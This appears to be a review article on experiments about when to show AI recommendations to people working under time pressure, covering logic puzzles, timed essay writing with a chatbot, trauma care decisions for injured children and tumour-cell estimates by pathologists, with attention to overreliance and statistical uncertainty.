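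Participants worked with no AI, with AI-before, with AI-after, or with a mix in which each puzzle was randomly assigned one of the three. Those under time pressure saw a 60-second countdown for each puzzle, which they could overrun, and a second countdown for the whole session. Everyone had first passed a set of practice puzzles. Participants received a flat $7, and the top performer in each condition received another $3, so most people had little financial incentive to be fast or accurate.

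### When the same people worked with and without timers

In the first experiment, with 159 people, timers appeared in two of four five-minute blocks. People in the AI-before group followed 51% of bad recommendations without timers and 56% with them, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). In the AI-after group, the figures were 37% without timers and 42% with them.

Both groups worked nine seconds faster per puzzle when the timers were on. The AI-before group went from 48 seconds to 39, and the AI-after group from 65 to 56. The AI-before group was therefore 17 seconds faster per puzzle with or without time pressure, and the experiment provides no evidence that a deadline changes which order is better.

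It was a poor test, however, because effects carried over from one block to the next. People whose first block was untimed were answering about as fast by their second untimed block as they did under time pressure.

People's consistency across blocks is a further sign of this. Overreliance in the first block predicted a person's overreliance in the other three if the first block was timed (p = 0.006) but not if it was untimed (p = 0.64), although fewer people were in the untimed comparison. Most of the "no time pressure" figures therefore come from people who were already used to working quickly.

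### When different people worked with and without timers

The second experiment avoided this problem by giving each of 316 people a single 20-minute session, either with timers throughout or with none.

| Help | Accuracy, no timers | Accuracy, timers | Seconds, no timers | Seconds, timers | Overreliance, no timers | Overreliance, timers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.51 | 86 | 44 | – | – |
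| AI-before | 0.77 | 0.74 | 76 | 41 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| AI-after | 0.79 | 0.76 | 79 | 55 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Mixed | 0.73 | 0.73 | 76 | 54 | 0.50 | 0.44 |

This time, overreliance in the AI-before order rose significantly under time pressure, from 41% to 59% (p = 0.008). With timers on, the AI-before group answered 14 seconds faster than the AI-after group (p = 0.02) and followed more bad recommendations (p = 0.04), but the two groups were about equally accurate. Without timers, Swaroop and colleagues found no significant difference between the types of AI help in accuracy, time or overreliance. They conclude that AI-before offers the better accuracy-time tradeoff under time pressure, and that the types of help are equally good otherwise.

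The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the contrast, which depends on an interaction between time pressure and order. Time pressure raised overreliance by 18 percentage points in the AI-before order and by 8 in the AI-after order. The standard errors that Swaroop and colleagues report imply a standard error of about 8.5 points for this 10-point gap, so chance could easily have produced it. Chance could also easily explain the difference in speed. The timers reduced the time per puzzle by 35 seconds with AI-before and 24 with AI-after, and the standard error of that 11-second gap is nearly 9 seconds.

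The mixed condition gives another reason for doubt, because the same people used both orders. Without timers, they took 60 seconds on AI-before puzzles and 95 on AI-after puzzles. With timers, they took 43 and 66 seconds. AI-before saved them just over a third of the time in both cases. It seems to be faster with or without a timer, and the separate untimed groups may have had nearly equal times (76 and 79 seconds) because of who happened to be in them.

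Swaroop and colleagues included the mix to test for the scarcity effect, Noti and Chen's earlier finding that people rely on advice more when they see it less often. Without timers, people in the mixed condition followed more bad AI-before recommendations than people who always received AI-before help (p = 0.001). With timers, there was no such increase, perhaps because time pressure had already raised overreliance in the group that always saw the AI's output first.

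The mixed group's results differed between the two experiments, so it is hard to predict what would happen if a hospital showed the recommendation before a first answer in some cases and after it in others. In the first experiment, the mixed group did worst of the three groups with AI help under time pressure, with an accuracy of 0.65 and overreliance of 65%. In the second, its accuracy under time pressure was close to that of the other two AI groups, and its overreliance was no higher than the AI-after group's.

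### Why accuracy held up when overreliance rose

Accuracy in the AI-before group fell only from 0.77 to 0.74, although overreliance rose from 41% to 59%. Because 40% of the recommendations were bad, the 18-point increase means people accepted about seven more bad recommendations in every 100 puzzles. They could have lost up to seven points if all seven had been for wrong medicines, or up to three and a half if all had been for inferior medicines.

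The actual loss was three points. People may mainly have accepted more of the inferior medicines, or they may have accepted more wrong ones and made up for it by also accepting more of the best ones. Swaroop and colleagues don't report these cases separately. The difference would matter a great deal to the emergency physician, because taking an adequate treatment when there is no time to look for the ideal one may be good judgment, while taking a useless one is a failure to check.

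Time pressure also increased the benefit of the AI's help. The accuracy of people working alone fell from 0.66 without timers to 0.51 with them, so AI-before help raised accuracy by 11 percentage points without timers and 23 with them. The 0.66 figure is fairly uncertain because Swaroop and colleagues assigned only half as many people to that condition. The first experiment found no such drop in unaided accuracy (0.58 without timers and 0.59 with them), though carry-over could have hidden one.

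In the second experiment, every group that had AI help was more accurate on average than both the AI, which scored 0.70, and people working alone. Although participants followed around half of the bad recommendations, they achieved complementarity on these averages. They could do so because the rules on the screen let anyone with enough time work out the right answer for themselves.

### Points per minute

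One way to combine speed and accuracy is to work out how many points people earned per minute:

Points per minute = average accuracy × 60 / average seconds per puzzle

For AI-before under time pressure, this is 0.74 × 60 / 41, or 1.08. The table gives the second experiment's results, calculated from the group averages.

| Help | No timers | Timers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| AI-before | 0.61 | 1.08 |
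| AI-after | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Mixed | 0.58 | 0.81 |

At the timed pace, someone with AI-before help would treat about 29 aliens in a 20-minute session and earn 22 points, while someone with AI-after help would treat about 22 and earn 17. If more patients are always waiting and leaving a patient untreated is as bad as treating one wrongly, AI-before is better under time pressure.

Few real jobs meet those conditions. The measure rewards speed so heavily that people would score best by not using their own judgment at all. A participant who clicked on the AI's medicine after five seconds, without reading the puzzle, would earn 0.70 × 60 / 5 = 8.4 points per minute, about eight times the best figure in the table. Even people working alone scored better under time pressure, although they got far more puzzles wrong, because they took only about half as long.

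It is also the wrong yardstick when one error is very costly. Suppose that every point a person fails to earn does damage worth c points, so that the value of a puzzle is:

Value = accuracy − c × (1 − accuracy)

When c is zero, the calculation is the one in the table. When c is about 2.1, AI-before and AI-after are worth the same per minute under time pressure. When c is 2.5, AI-after is worth more, at 0.17 points per minute against 0.13. Above about 3, both orders do more harm than good, and a faster rate increases the harm. The switch depends on a two-point difference in accuracy between the orders, which could be due to chance, so the exact threshold means little. But even a moderate penalty for errors is enough to cancel a large advantage in speed.

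If the number of patients is fixed, it makes more sense to weigh the extra time against the gain in accuracy. Under time pressure, AI-after took 14 more seconds per puzzle, or about 23 minutes per 100 puzzles, for a possible gain of two points. A pathologist who has to finish a stack of slides by the evening might find that too slow, while one with a quiet afternoon might not. A rate is no use to a physician with one patient and 30 seconds, because she needs to know which order gives her the better chance of being right when the time is up. The alien puzzles don't show this because participants could run past the countdown.

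### What the puzzles leave out

Swaroop and colleagues' experiments cannot isolate the explanation's effect because everyone who received the AI's recommendation also received its explanation. A hurried participant in the AI-before group may have checked the intermediate symptom and found that the medicine worked, or may have copied the recommendation without looking at the reason. Either would count as overreliance if a better medicine was available. Without the explanation, overreliance under time pressure might have been higher, lower, or the same. Swaroop and colleagues ask whether a recommendation alone would give similar results.

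These explanations were also unusually easy to verify because the relevant rules and symptoms were all on the same screen. The two orders might compare differently if the explanations were highlighted words or a generated paragraph, especially if those take longer to read.

The puzzles may also have understated the benefit of AI-after. Asking for a first answer is meant to stop people from accepting a recommendation without thinking, but Swaroop and colleagues point out that an unfamiliar logic puzzle may already make people think carefully, leaving less for AI-after to improve. An experienced doctor, by contrast, often recognises a condition quickly and might accept or dismiss a recommendation based on that first impression.

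### Time for the first answer and time to revise

In the AI-after order, a deadline can limit the time people have to form their own answer, the time they have to reconsider it, or both. Swaroop and colleagues limited both. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) examined the two limits separately in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, using a spatial-reasoning task and a count-estimation task. Participants first answered without the AI, then saw its suggestion and gave a final answer.

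Swaroop and colleagues report that people usually relied more on the AI when they had more time to revise their first answer. The effect of the time they had before giving that answer depended on the task. People tended to stick with their first answers.

This seems to conflict with the results from experiments that showed the recommendation first, where people under time pressure followed more bad recommendations. Anchoring would explain both results, because people start from the AI's recommendation in one order and from their own answer in the other. Suppose someone is estimating the number of people in a photograph, and their own impression is 40 while the AI's estimate is 60. Suppose also that they adjust their starting point by 12 when they have plenty of time and by 6 when they are in a hurry.

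| Order | Starting point | Final estimate with time | Final estimate in a hurry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-before | 60 (the AI's estimate) | 48 | 54 |
| AI-after | 40 (the person's own) | 52 | 46 |

Time pressure halves the adjustment in both rows, which moves the final estimate closer to the AI's in the first row and further from it in the second. In the second row, where people see the AI's recommendation after giving a first answer, the weight of advice falls from 0.6 to 0.3. To predict whether a deadline will make people rely on an AI more or less, a designer therefore has to know whether they see its recommendation before or after their own first answer.

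Anchoring is only one possible explanation for what Cao and colleagues found. People with little time to revise may not take in the suggestion, or may not think it worth the effort to change an answer they have already entered. They may also run out of time before changing it. Each of these would reduce reliance on the suggestion even if the first answer did not influence their judgment.

The theory also fits poorly with the results for the AI-after group in the alien puzzles. If hurried people cling to their first answers, they should follow fewer bad recommendations, but overreliance in that group rose slightly, from 36% to 44%. A likely reason is that hurry also made the first answers worse. People who know they rushed may be more willing to accept the AI's recommendation. Rushed people are also more likely to make the AI's mistake on their own, which Swaroop and colleagues count as overreliance.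 This would partly offset any reduction in overreliance from clinging to first answers.

The face-matching experiment fits this account. Hua and colleagues shortened the viewing time but not the time to revise, and people who had less viewing time changed slightly more of their answers.

If an emergency physician has 30 seconds to decide and must answer before she sees the AI's recommendation, she may spend 25 of them on her own assessment. With five seconds left to reconsider, she will probably keep her first answer, whether the AI's advice is bad or good. Suppose her rushed first answers are right 60% of the time, the AI is right 90% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree about 42 patients in 100, and the AI will be right about 36 of those. Having her answer first would then do far more harm than good if it encourages her to keep that answer. If the AI were right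 only half the time, she would be right in 30 of their 50 disagreements, so keeping her answer would usually be the better choice.

### Studies that changed the timing in other ways

Two further experiments did not test the best moment to show a recommendation, though they are easily mistaken for such tests. In *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026), 17 people doing a virtual-reality task had 2.5 seconds to decide whether an object seen from a drone was a target. They worked with a fast AI and with a slower, more accurate one. When the AI's cue was misleading, people were right 50.2% of the time with the fast AI and 61.1% with the slow one.

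Baker and colleagues attribute the lower figure to "blind compliance" with instant advice. But the two AIs differed in accuracy as well as speed, so the experiment cannot show which difference mattered. The 50.2% figure also doesn't look like blind compliance, because someone who always followed a misleading cue in a choice between two answers would never be right. People must have resisted about half of the fast AI's misleading cues.

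Humr and Canan (2024), in *Intermediate Judgments and Trust in Artificial Intelligence-Supported Decision-Making*, varied how people had to respond to advice they could already see. They asked 192 people, including 43 students at a graduate school for military officers, to act as image analysts. Each picture came with labels from a simulated AI that identified and counted the objects in it. Some people had to state whether they agreed with the AI, while others only acknowledged its advice. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they were to delegate the decision to the AI in future.

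Humr and Canan gave people between 5 and 35 seconds for that rating and did not let them move on early. Both groups saw the AI's output from the start, before giving any answer of their own. The study measured willingness to delegate, not whether people made good decisions. The simulated AI was right only 48% of the time, and participants were not told this.

People who had stated a judgment were more willing to delegate than those who had not. To test whether the act of judging had changed their minds, Humr and Canan used the law of total probability. If judging made no difference, the share of people willing to delegate in the group that only acknowledged the advice should match this sum from the group that judged it:

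(share who agreed × share of those who would delegate) + (share who disagreed × share of those who would delegate)

Humr and Canan counted ratings of 75 or more as willingness to delegate, and found that the two conditions differed at most time settings. The gap was largest at 5 and 25 seconds, so it did not steadily grow or shrink as people had more time. They model the result with the mathematics of quantum probability, in which asking a question can change the state of mind it is meant to measure.

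The increase in trust is the opposite of what usually happens when people give a first answer before seeing the AI's output. The difference may be that a physician who first writes "no scan" has her own position to defend when the AI disagrees, while one who is asked only whether she agrees with "scan" does not. Pressing "agree" may also make her more willing to let the AI make the next decision. A hospital that adds an agree-or-disagree button as a safeguard should not expect it to work like a first answer.

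## Experiments on early and late chatbot access in a timed writing task

An agree-or-disagree button works when the AI has proposed an answer, but many jobs also require people to justify a decision in writing, and they use AI differently for that. For example, a hospital manager might have an hour and a folder of reports to write a case for or against buying a scanner. She can ask a chatbot to summarise a report, list the arguments on each side, or say what it would decide.

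A doctor choosing between two diagnoses can give a complete answer without reading the AI's explanation, but the manager mostly has to write reasons, and the chatbot's reasons become material for her text. She therefore has cause to read them even in a hurry. She also faces a different danger, which is that she may never look for the arguments the chatbot left out, even if she accepts nothing false.

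### A council decision on contaminated water

Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, gave a timed writing task to 393 online participants in the United States. Each played a city council member in a town with contaminated water. The company responsible had offered to address the contamination if the city dropped its lawsuits and future liability claims, and participants wrote an essay explaining whether to accept.

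Participants had seven documents to work from, including a leaked estimate of the cleanup costs, a government brochure on the chemical's toxicity and a pamphlet from a group that opposed the offer. An interview with the company's founder on his 90th birthday was there as a distraction.

Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes, with a countdown on the screen, and the page moved on when time ran out. In a pilot with no time limit, people took 20 minutes on average, so the 10-minute limit put participants under time pressure, while 30 minutes was more than most would have used.

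The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and could answer questions about all seven documents. Some participants had it for the first third of the time (early access), some for the last third (late access), some throughout (continuous access) and some not at all. Each participant worked under one combination of access and time limit.

Zhi and colleagues scored the essays by counting:

Essay score = valid arguments + references to documents + judgments of a source's trustworthiness − fabrications − writing errors − repeated arguments

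An argument was valid if it appeared on a predefined list of arguments that the documents support. An essay with five valid arguments, two references and one comment on a source's reliability, but one repeated argument and two writing errors, would score 5. Accepting the offer earned no more than rejecting it.

The score therefore measures how thoroughly people argued, not whether they reached a good decision. The experiment also doesn't measure overreliance, because the researchers planted no errors and found none when they tested the chatbot's account of the documents.

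### Early access won at 10 minutes and lost its lead at 30

The table shows average essay scores, adjusted for differences among participants, such as their attitudes to AI. Asterisks mark statistically significant gains from the extra time.

| Chatbot access | 10 minutes | 30 minutes | Gain from extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 3.80 | 4.51 | 0.71 |
| Continuous | 3.49 | 4.71 | 1.22* |
| Late | 1.86 | 5.77 | 3.91* |
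| None | 2.75 | 5.76 | 3.01* |

The effect of access depended on the time limit (p < 0.001 for the interaction). With 10 minutes, people with early access (p < 0.01) or continuous access (p < 0.05) scored significantly higher than those with late access. No other difference at 10 minutes was significant: neither early nor continuous access was significantly better than having no chatbot, and late access was not significantly worse. For hurried writers, the experiment therefore gives stronger evidence for providing a chatbot early rather than late than for providing one at all.

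With 30 minutes, no two groups differed significantly. In their results section, Zhi and colleagues call the lower scores of people who began with the chatbot a trend, but in their abstract they write without qualification that access from the start "impaired" performance.

Early access was 1.94 points ahead of late access at 10 minutes and 1.26 points behind at 30 minutes. This 3.2-point swing has a standard error of about 0.86, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The 1.26-point deficit has a standard error of about 0.59, so on its own it would not be statistically significant after correction for the many pairs compared.

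Pooling the groups gives a somewhat firmer result. At 30 minutes, people who began alone scored about 1.2 points higher on average than people who began with the chatbot, with a standard error of about 0.4. But choosing which groups to pool after seeing the averages tends to exaggerate such differences. It seems safe to say that early access loses its advantage when people have more time, and it likely becomes a disadvantage.

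This is much stronger evidence than the alien puzzles gave that the best moment for AI help depends on the deadline. In the puzzles, chance could explain the change in the gap between AI-before and AI-after. In the writing task, however, late access with a 30-minute limit was no better than having no chatbot (5.77 against 5.76). Those participants may have done well because they worked alone for 20 minutes, and the chatbot may have added nothing to their score.

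### What people did with the chatbot

At 10 minutes, 38% of the late-access group barely used the chatbot or avoided it. The chatbot's replies to the late-access group still contained an average of 2.28 valid arguments, close to the early-access group's 2.72. But the late-access group added an average of only 0.68 arguments to their essays after the chatbot became available. They seem to have received useful material without enough time to work it in.

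The late group scored 1.94 points lower than the early group, but only 1.14 points of that gap came from making fewer valid arguments (2.58 versus 3.72). The other 0.8 points came from references, comments on sources and penalties. Perhaps people who stopped to question a chatbot in the last three minutes had no time left to tidy their essays.

The early group's small gain from an extra 20 minutes is harder to explain. Zhi and colleagues suggest that the chatbot's first replies anchored people, who then explored less. The researchers counted the arguments in each essay that did not appear in the chatbot's replies to that person. With 30 minutes instead of 10, this number rose by 1.80 in the late group and 2.10 in the group with no chatbot, but by only 0.28 in the early group and 0.07 in the group with continuous access.

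The way the measure counts arguments partly determines that comparison. Every argument counts as the writer's own when there is no chatbot. The chatbot supplied an average of 6.73 valid arguments in 30 minutes of continuous access, so one of these that a writer also thought of independently would often count as an overlap.

Records of which documents people opened don't have this problem. At 30 minutes, people with continuous chatbot access consulted an average of 2.42 documents while writing, compared with 3.63 for those without a chatbot. This fits anchoring, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that people stopped once they had an acceptable essay. Participants received a flat fee, so they earned nothing extra for further work.

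People who began with the chatbot also remembered less of what they had read. After the essay, participants summarised each document's main idea from memory, earning one point per document. At 10 minutes, all four groups scored about 2 out of 7. At 30 minutes, they averaged 2.99 with no chatbot, 2.56 with late access, 2.23 with early access and 2.03 with continuous access. Only the difference between continuous access and no chatbot was significant (p < 0.05), though the difference between early access and no chatbot was close (p < 0.1). A council member who has to defend her decision at a meeting may need that knowledge, even if her essay is adequate.

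Late access had one benefit that the essay score does not measure, which was that essays were less one-sided than those written without a chatbot. Zhi and colleagues measured one-sidedness as the difference between the number of arguments for the offer and the number against it. At 30 minutes, the difference was 3.42 with late access and 4.41 with no chatbot (p < 0.05), although both groups made just over five arguments. If every argument was either for or against the offer, the weaker side got about 0.9 arguments per essay with late access and 0.4 without the chatbot.

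One participant had already decided and written the essay when the chatbot became available, then asked it whether the city should accept. The reply listed pros and cons, and the participant added a point about the financial relief the offer would bring. After 20 minutes with the documents, the participant could use the chatbot to check a finished argument. When the time limit was 10 minutes, participants with late access also wrote less one-sided essays than those with early access, but mainly because their essays contained fewer arguments of any kind.

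### How far the result reaches

With the 10-minute limit, people given late access had the chatbot for three minutes and 20 seconds, and they also had to finish writing in that time. A different split, such as five minutes alone and five with the chatbot, might have harmed performance less. The experiment used only two time limits, 10 and 30 minutes, so it cannot show at what point between them the advantage of early access disappears.

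Continuous access is the closest to ordinary use, since few employers would switch a chatbot off after a third of the time. Participants with continuous access scored close to those with early access at both time limits, which suggests that people who have a chatbot throughout tend to start with it.

A language model did most of the grading. One researcher scored 100 essays by hand and agreed with the model 94.7% of the time on whether an essay contained a given argument. The model might give higher scores to essays that sound like a chatbot, but that would raise the scores of people with early access at both time limits, so it is unlikely to explain a reversal between them.

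The choice of chatbot matters more, because GPT-4o is far behind current models and the score rises with the number of valid arguments. A current model might list most of the valid arguments in a single reply, which could make even three minutes of late access worthwhile and remove the disadvantage of early access at 30 minutes. But it might also give people less reason to open the documents.

All the results also come from one scenario, which the researchers chose because it needs no specialist knowledge. An experienced council member who already knows the usual arguments about liability would gain less from a summary and might be less inclined to consider only the points the chatbot raised.

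### Early and late help without a shorter deadline

Before this experiment, studies that gave people enough time had tended to favour late access. Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) measured learning in *Math Education with Large Language Models*. About 1,200 people practised mathematics problems, either trying each one before they saw the answer or seeing the answer first. Some also received an AI-written explanation. Kumar and colleagues found that the explanations improved scores on a later test taken without help, most of all for people who had tried the problems first.

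The review *LLMs4All* (2025) gives approximate figures for people who received standard explanations. Those who tried first got 65–70% of the test questions right, while those who saw the answer first got 50–55% right. During practice, the group that tried first had been right only 35–40% of the time, compared with 85–90% for the other group. Lower accuracy in practice is acceptable for a student preparing for a later test, but not for an emergency physician who needs the right answer for the current patient.

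In *Timing Matters*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to think of ideas supporting a claim about health. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, and half had to write three ideas of their own first. The second group's ideas overlapped less with the AI's (p = 0.006), and its members felt more ownership of them. They also produced more ideas, 5.6 on average against 3.9, though the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.063). They took about 12 minutes, while the first group took under 10, and they might not have had that extra time under a deadline.

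Late access can depend on the writer's progress instead of a set time. In *Who Thinks First?*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) had 398 people write about the four-day working week. In one group, the chatbot would discuss the task but would not generate text until the writer had stated a position and one argument for it. In another group, the chatbot would generate text after a matching delay, regardless of what the writer had written.

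Afterwards, all participants checked AI-written passages for errors without help. Su and colleagues found that people who had unlocked the feature by writing finished this second task faster than those who had waited for it, and were about as accurate. The first group spent longer writing than people who had the feature from the start, but no longer overall. The time limits were only suggestions, though, so a slow writer facing a tight deadline could still get no access at all.

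Teams did better when a chatbot helped them early, even with the same time limit. In *It depends on the timing*, Yan and Gurkan (2023) gave 47 four-person teams 15 minutes to rank five energy drinks by likely profit. Each member knew some facts that others lacked, and a scripted chatbot posted three useful facts, starting either at the beginning or halfway through. Teams that got them early scored 8.24 out of 12, compared with 6.54 for the others.

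*Chatbot Catalysts* (Gurkan and Yan, 2023), a later analysis by the same researchers, puts the scores at 8.16 and 6.57 (p = 0.03). They found that teams with early help shared and discussed more information in the first half, and suggest that members copied the chatbot's example. The late teams also had less time to use what the chatbot told them, because its last fact arrived with three and a half minutes left. The hurried essay writers had about as long with their late chatbot.

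## Experiments with doctors and pathologists working against the clock

Most participants in timed experiments have been online workers or students doing a task they learned a few minutes earlier. An experienced emergency physician may need only 30 seconds to form a good answer without an AI, and she is responsible for the outcome.

Trained doctors can still make more mistakes when they are hurried. In *The PERFORM Study*, obstetrics and gynaecology residents (doctors in specialist training) answered 73.2% of questions correctly without a time limit and 49.6% with one, or 56.5% after an adjustment for question difficulty. The review *How Do Contexts Affect Physicians' Clinical Reasoning?* describes an experiment in which 42 physicians worked through written cases and some were made to feel that they were falling behind. Those physicians worked faster and made more diagnostic errors. Two other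 experiments in the review did not find this, including one with 46 emergency physicians and 152 less experienced doctors. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* reports that several studies encouraged doctors to slow down and found little or no gain in accuracy. A deadline probably matters most when it takes away time that the doctor would have used well.

### Treatment decisions for injured children

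Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, tested AI help with people who make urgent decisions at work. They first asked 19 physicians at a children's hospital what an AI display should show while a team treats a critically injured child. Seventeen wanted a recommended treatment, 15 wanted the probability that the child would need it, and 15 wanted the patient information behind it. Only three wanted to know how the developers had built the model, and only three how well it performed.

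The researchers then interviewed nine emergency physicians, who asked for an uncluttered screen that flagged abnormal readings and showed whether the readings were getting better or worse. Some found a risk level hard to interpret by itself. One said that "medium risk" would leave it unclear whether the AI recommended treatment. The physicians also worried about the legal consequences of overruling a recommendation, especially if the hospital kept it in the patient's record.

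Thirty-five trauma providers from six US hospital systems, nearly all of them surgeons and physicians, worked through 12 cases drawn from real patients, all children. In each case, a recorded voice read the ambulance crew's report and then the examination findings. The recordings averaged 91 seconds. Participants decided whether the child needed a blood transfusion and whether the child needed neurosurgery. They could answer at any point until 30 seconds after the recording ended, and a countdown showed the time left.

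Each participant worked on three cases without AI. For another three, a screen summarised the patient's information as the voice reported it. For the remaining six, the screen showed the same summary, then added a risk estimate and a recommendation for each treatment when the recording ended. The researchers simulated the AI, and three of the 12 recommendations each participant saw were deliberately wrong. They told participants that the AI could make mistakes, but not how often. They left one participant out of the accuracy analysis because of trouble viewing the videos, so it covers 34 people and 816 decisions.

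| Comparison | Odds ratio for a correct decision | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Summary and recommendation, against no AI | 1.80 | 1.21 to 2.70 |
| Summary alone, against no AI | 1.26 | 0.79 to 1.98 |
| Summary and recommendation, against summary alone | 1.44 | 0.96 to 2.14 |

The odds are the share of right decisions divided by the share of wrong ones, and an odds ratio above 1 favours the first kind of help named in each row. Only the first comparison was statistically significant. Without AI, providers made the right decision about 56% of the time. An odds ratio of 1.80 would raise that to about 70%, but the raw figure with the full display was about 65%. These two figures differ because the odds ratio adjusts for the difficulty of the decision, the provider's specialty and other factors.

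The full display was therefore better than no AI, but the experiment does not establish how much of the benefit came from the recommendation and how much from the summary. The effect of the summary alone could be anywhere from slightly lowering the odds of a right decision to almost doubling them. The summary may have helped people who took the time to use it. With it, 65% of final answers chosen after the recording were right, compared with 55% of those chosen during it. Without AI, 55% of the later answers and 56% of the earlier ones were right. But people chose when to answer, so those who waited may simply have been more careful.

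Neither display detectably changed how long people took to give their first answer (p = 0.87) or their final one (p = 0.34). Everyone worked at the pace of the recording, so the AI had little opportunity to slow anyone down. In *AI-Assisted Cardiovascular Risk Assessment by General Practitioners in Resource-Constrained Indonesian Settings*, doctors with an AI aid decided about ten seconds (12%) faster than doctors without one.

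Mastrianni and colleagues gave all participants a time limit, so their experiment cannot show whether AI help matters more under time pressure. The limit also seems to have been fairly mild, since participants ran out of time before answering in only eight of the 816 decisions. The summary doubled as an explanation, and one interviewed physician said that it allowed a "peek under the hood of the model". No one saw a recommendation without the summary, so the experiment also cannot show whether this explanation made the recommendation more or less useful.

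### Recommendations that came too late

Providers often answered and moved on to the next case before the recommendation appeared. This happened in 103 of the 306 decisions meant to come with a correct recommendation and 31 of the 102 meant to come with an incorrect one. For about half of all decisions, providers gave an initial answer after the ambulance report and first vital signs, before they heard any examination findings. In 44 of the 408 transfusion decisions, they had answered by the time they heard how the child was injured.

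Providers who had already answered when the recommendation appeared usually kept their answer. When a correct recommendation contradicted a wrong answer, they switched to the right answer in 15 of 66 cases (23%). When an incorrect recommendation contradicted a right answer, they kept their answer in 29 of 31 cases (94%). This fits Cao and colleagues' finding that people tend to stick with a first answer when they have little time to revise it.

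These changes of mind are too few to explain the whole benefit of the full display. Fifteen corrections minus two new errors is a net gain of 13 decisions out of 408, or about three percentage points, whereas accuracy was about nine points higher than with no AI. Some providers gave their first answer only after seeing the recommendation, which may account for part of the difference. Easier cases or chance may also have contributed, because final answers chosen during the recording were right more often with the full display than with the summary alone (64% against 55%), even though the two screens were identical until the recording ended. The 64% is slightly inflated because it leaves out providers who later corrected a wrong answer, but including the original answers of everyone who changed their mind lowers it only to about 61%.

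If the recommendations improved decisions, providers should also have done better after correct ones than after incorrect ones. Mastrianni and colleagues found no significant difference (p = 0.47). They suggest that a conflicting recommendation made people reconsider, which could help even when the recommendation was wrong. However, only one provider changed from a wrong answer to a right one after an incorrect recommendation. There is reasonably good evidence that the full display helped, but weaker evidence that the recommendation was the reason.

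Showing the recommendation sooner would mean basing it on less information. An AI that reads X-rays can finish its analysis before the doctor opens the image, but in an emergency the AI receives each new finding at the same time as the team, or later. A recommendation after 20 seconds would reach almost everyone but would have to rely on the first part of the ambulance report. If it were wrong, the team might start preparing a transfusion the child did not need. A recommendation after 90 seconds could take account of the examination, but by then many providers would have made up their minds.

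The experiment's figures can be used to estimate roughly how much less accurate an earlier recommendation could be and still help as much as a late one. Suppose that providers are right 56% of the time before they see any advice, correct 23% of their errors after right advice, and abandon 6% of their right answers after wrong advice, and that their errors are unrelated to the AI's. A late recommendation that is right 75% of the time and reaches two-thirds of decisions would then produce a net gain of four or five right decisions per 100. An early one that reached every decision would produce the same gain if it were right only about 60% of the time. This estimate is probably too favorable to the early recommendation, because people who saw it before forming an opinion would probably follow more of its mistakes.

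Mastrianni and colleagues also propose that the AI could show how likely a pending result, such as a brain scan, is to change the recommendation, and how long the result will take. A doctor could then judge whether to wait for it.

### What the trauma providers said

Eighteen of the participants said they had considered the recommendations, and 12 said they had ignored them. One emergency physician found disagreement with the AI useful, even when the AI was wrong, "because it forces me to stop and think". A senior surgeon found it "discomfiting" to see a recommendation that differed from their own decision. Another physician had changed some answers without being sure the changes were right.

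Some of those who ignored the recommendations thought the advice lacked nuance. Others did not trust it because nobody had explained how the developers had trained the AI. Few physicians in the earlier survey had asked for that information, so a survey about what doctors want on a screen may not show what they need to know before they will rely on the AI. Hospitals could provide this information during staff training, when no patients are waiting for treatment.

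Participants worried less about the summary, which one surgical resident expected to be "pretty objective". But a summary also involves choices about what to show, and another resident pointed out that it could draw attention to the wrong facts or away from facts that nobody had reported. The display in the experiment did not list missing information, and Mastrianni and colleagues suggest that it should.

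### Pathologists with ten seconds per image

Rosbach and colleagues compared the decisions of 28 pathology experts with and without time pressure, and published three papers on the experiment. One examines what happens when the AI agrees with an expert's mistake. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) counts how often wrong AI advice overturned a correct estimate, and *Stuck on Suggestions* extends that analysis. The three papers count as one piece of evidence because they all describe 31 recruits, 28 of whom finished, and the same 20 images and 560 AI-assisted estimates.

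The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each image. Laboratories need this figure before certain genetic tests, because a test may miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells. The AI was a working model, very accurate on about half the images but with substantial errors on others. Its estimate always came with the example cells and optional coloured dots, which blurred along with the image under time pressure. Because nobody saw the estimate without this explanation, the experiment cannot show whether the explanation helped. *Stuck on Suggestions* raises the possibility that it increased the experts' trust, and so their reliance on the AI.

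The experts' weight of advice, measured from the estimates they had made alone two weeks earlier, averaged 0.48 without time pressure and 0.54 with it (p = 0.017). The other two papers give slightly different averages, 0.49 and 0.55. The increase suggests that the experts relied more on the AI under time pressure, but the measure counts any change in an estimate as movement towards the AI, even a change in the opposite direction.

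Suppose a pathologist first estimates 40%, then estimates again two weeks later and ignores the AI's figure of 60%. If her second estimate happens to be 45% or 35%, her weight of advice is 0.25 or 0.17, an average of 0.21. If hurry makes her less consistent and her second estimate is 50% or 30%, her weight of advice is 0.50 or 0.25, an average of 0.38, although the AI still had no influence on her. Hurried estimates were indeed less accurate when the experts worked alone, missing the true figure by 15.3 percentage points on average, compared with 13.6 for unhurried estimates.

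A regression in *Stuck on Suggestions* does take direction into account, and gives the AI's figure a weight of 0.41 without time pressure and 0.48 with it. But even a second estimate made without the AI would partly agree with the AI's figure, because both describe the same image. If the first estimate was rushed and unreliable, the regression could attribute to the AI some of the change that came from the pathologist's own second look. A group that repeated the task without AI would have shown how much of the increase in weight was due to the AI's influence.

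The AI made estimates more accurate overall (p < 0.01), and time pressure did not detectably change that benefit (p = 0.46 for the interaction). The average error with the AI's help was 11.7 points without time pressure and 12.2 points under time pressure.

The results look less favourable at the 25% minimum of tumour cells that one common test requires. In 67 of the 560 estimates, an expert moved from one side of this threshold to the other to agree with the AI. Twenty-nine of these changes corrected a mistake and 38 introduced one. Help that reduces the average error can therefore still do harm at a threshold that treatment decisions depend on.

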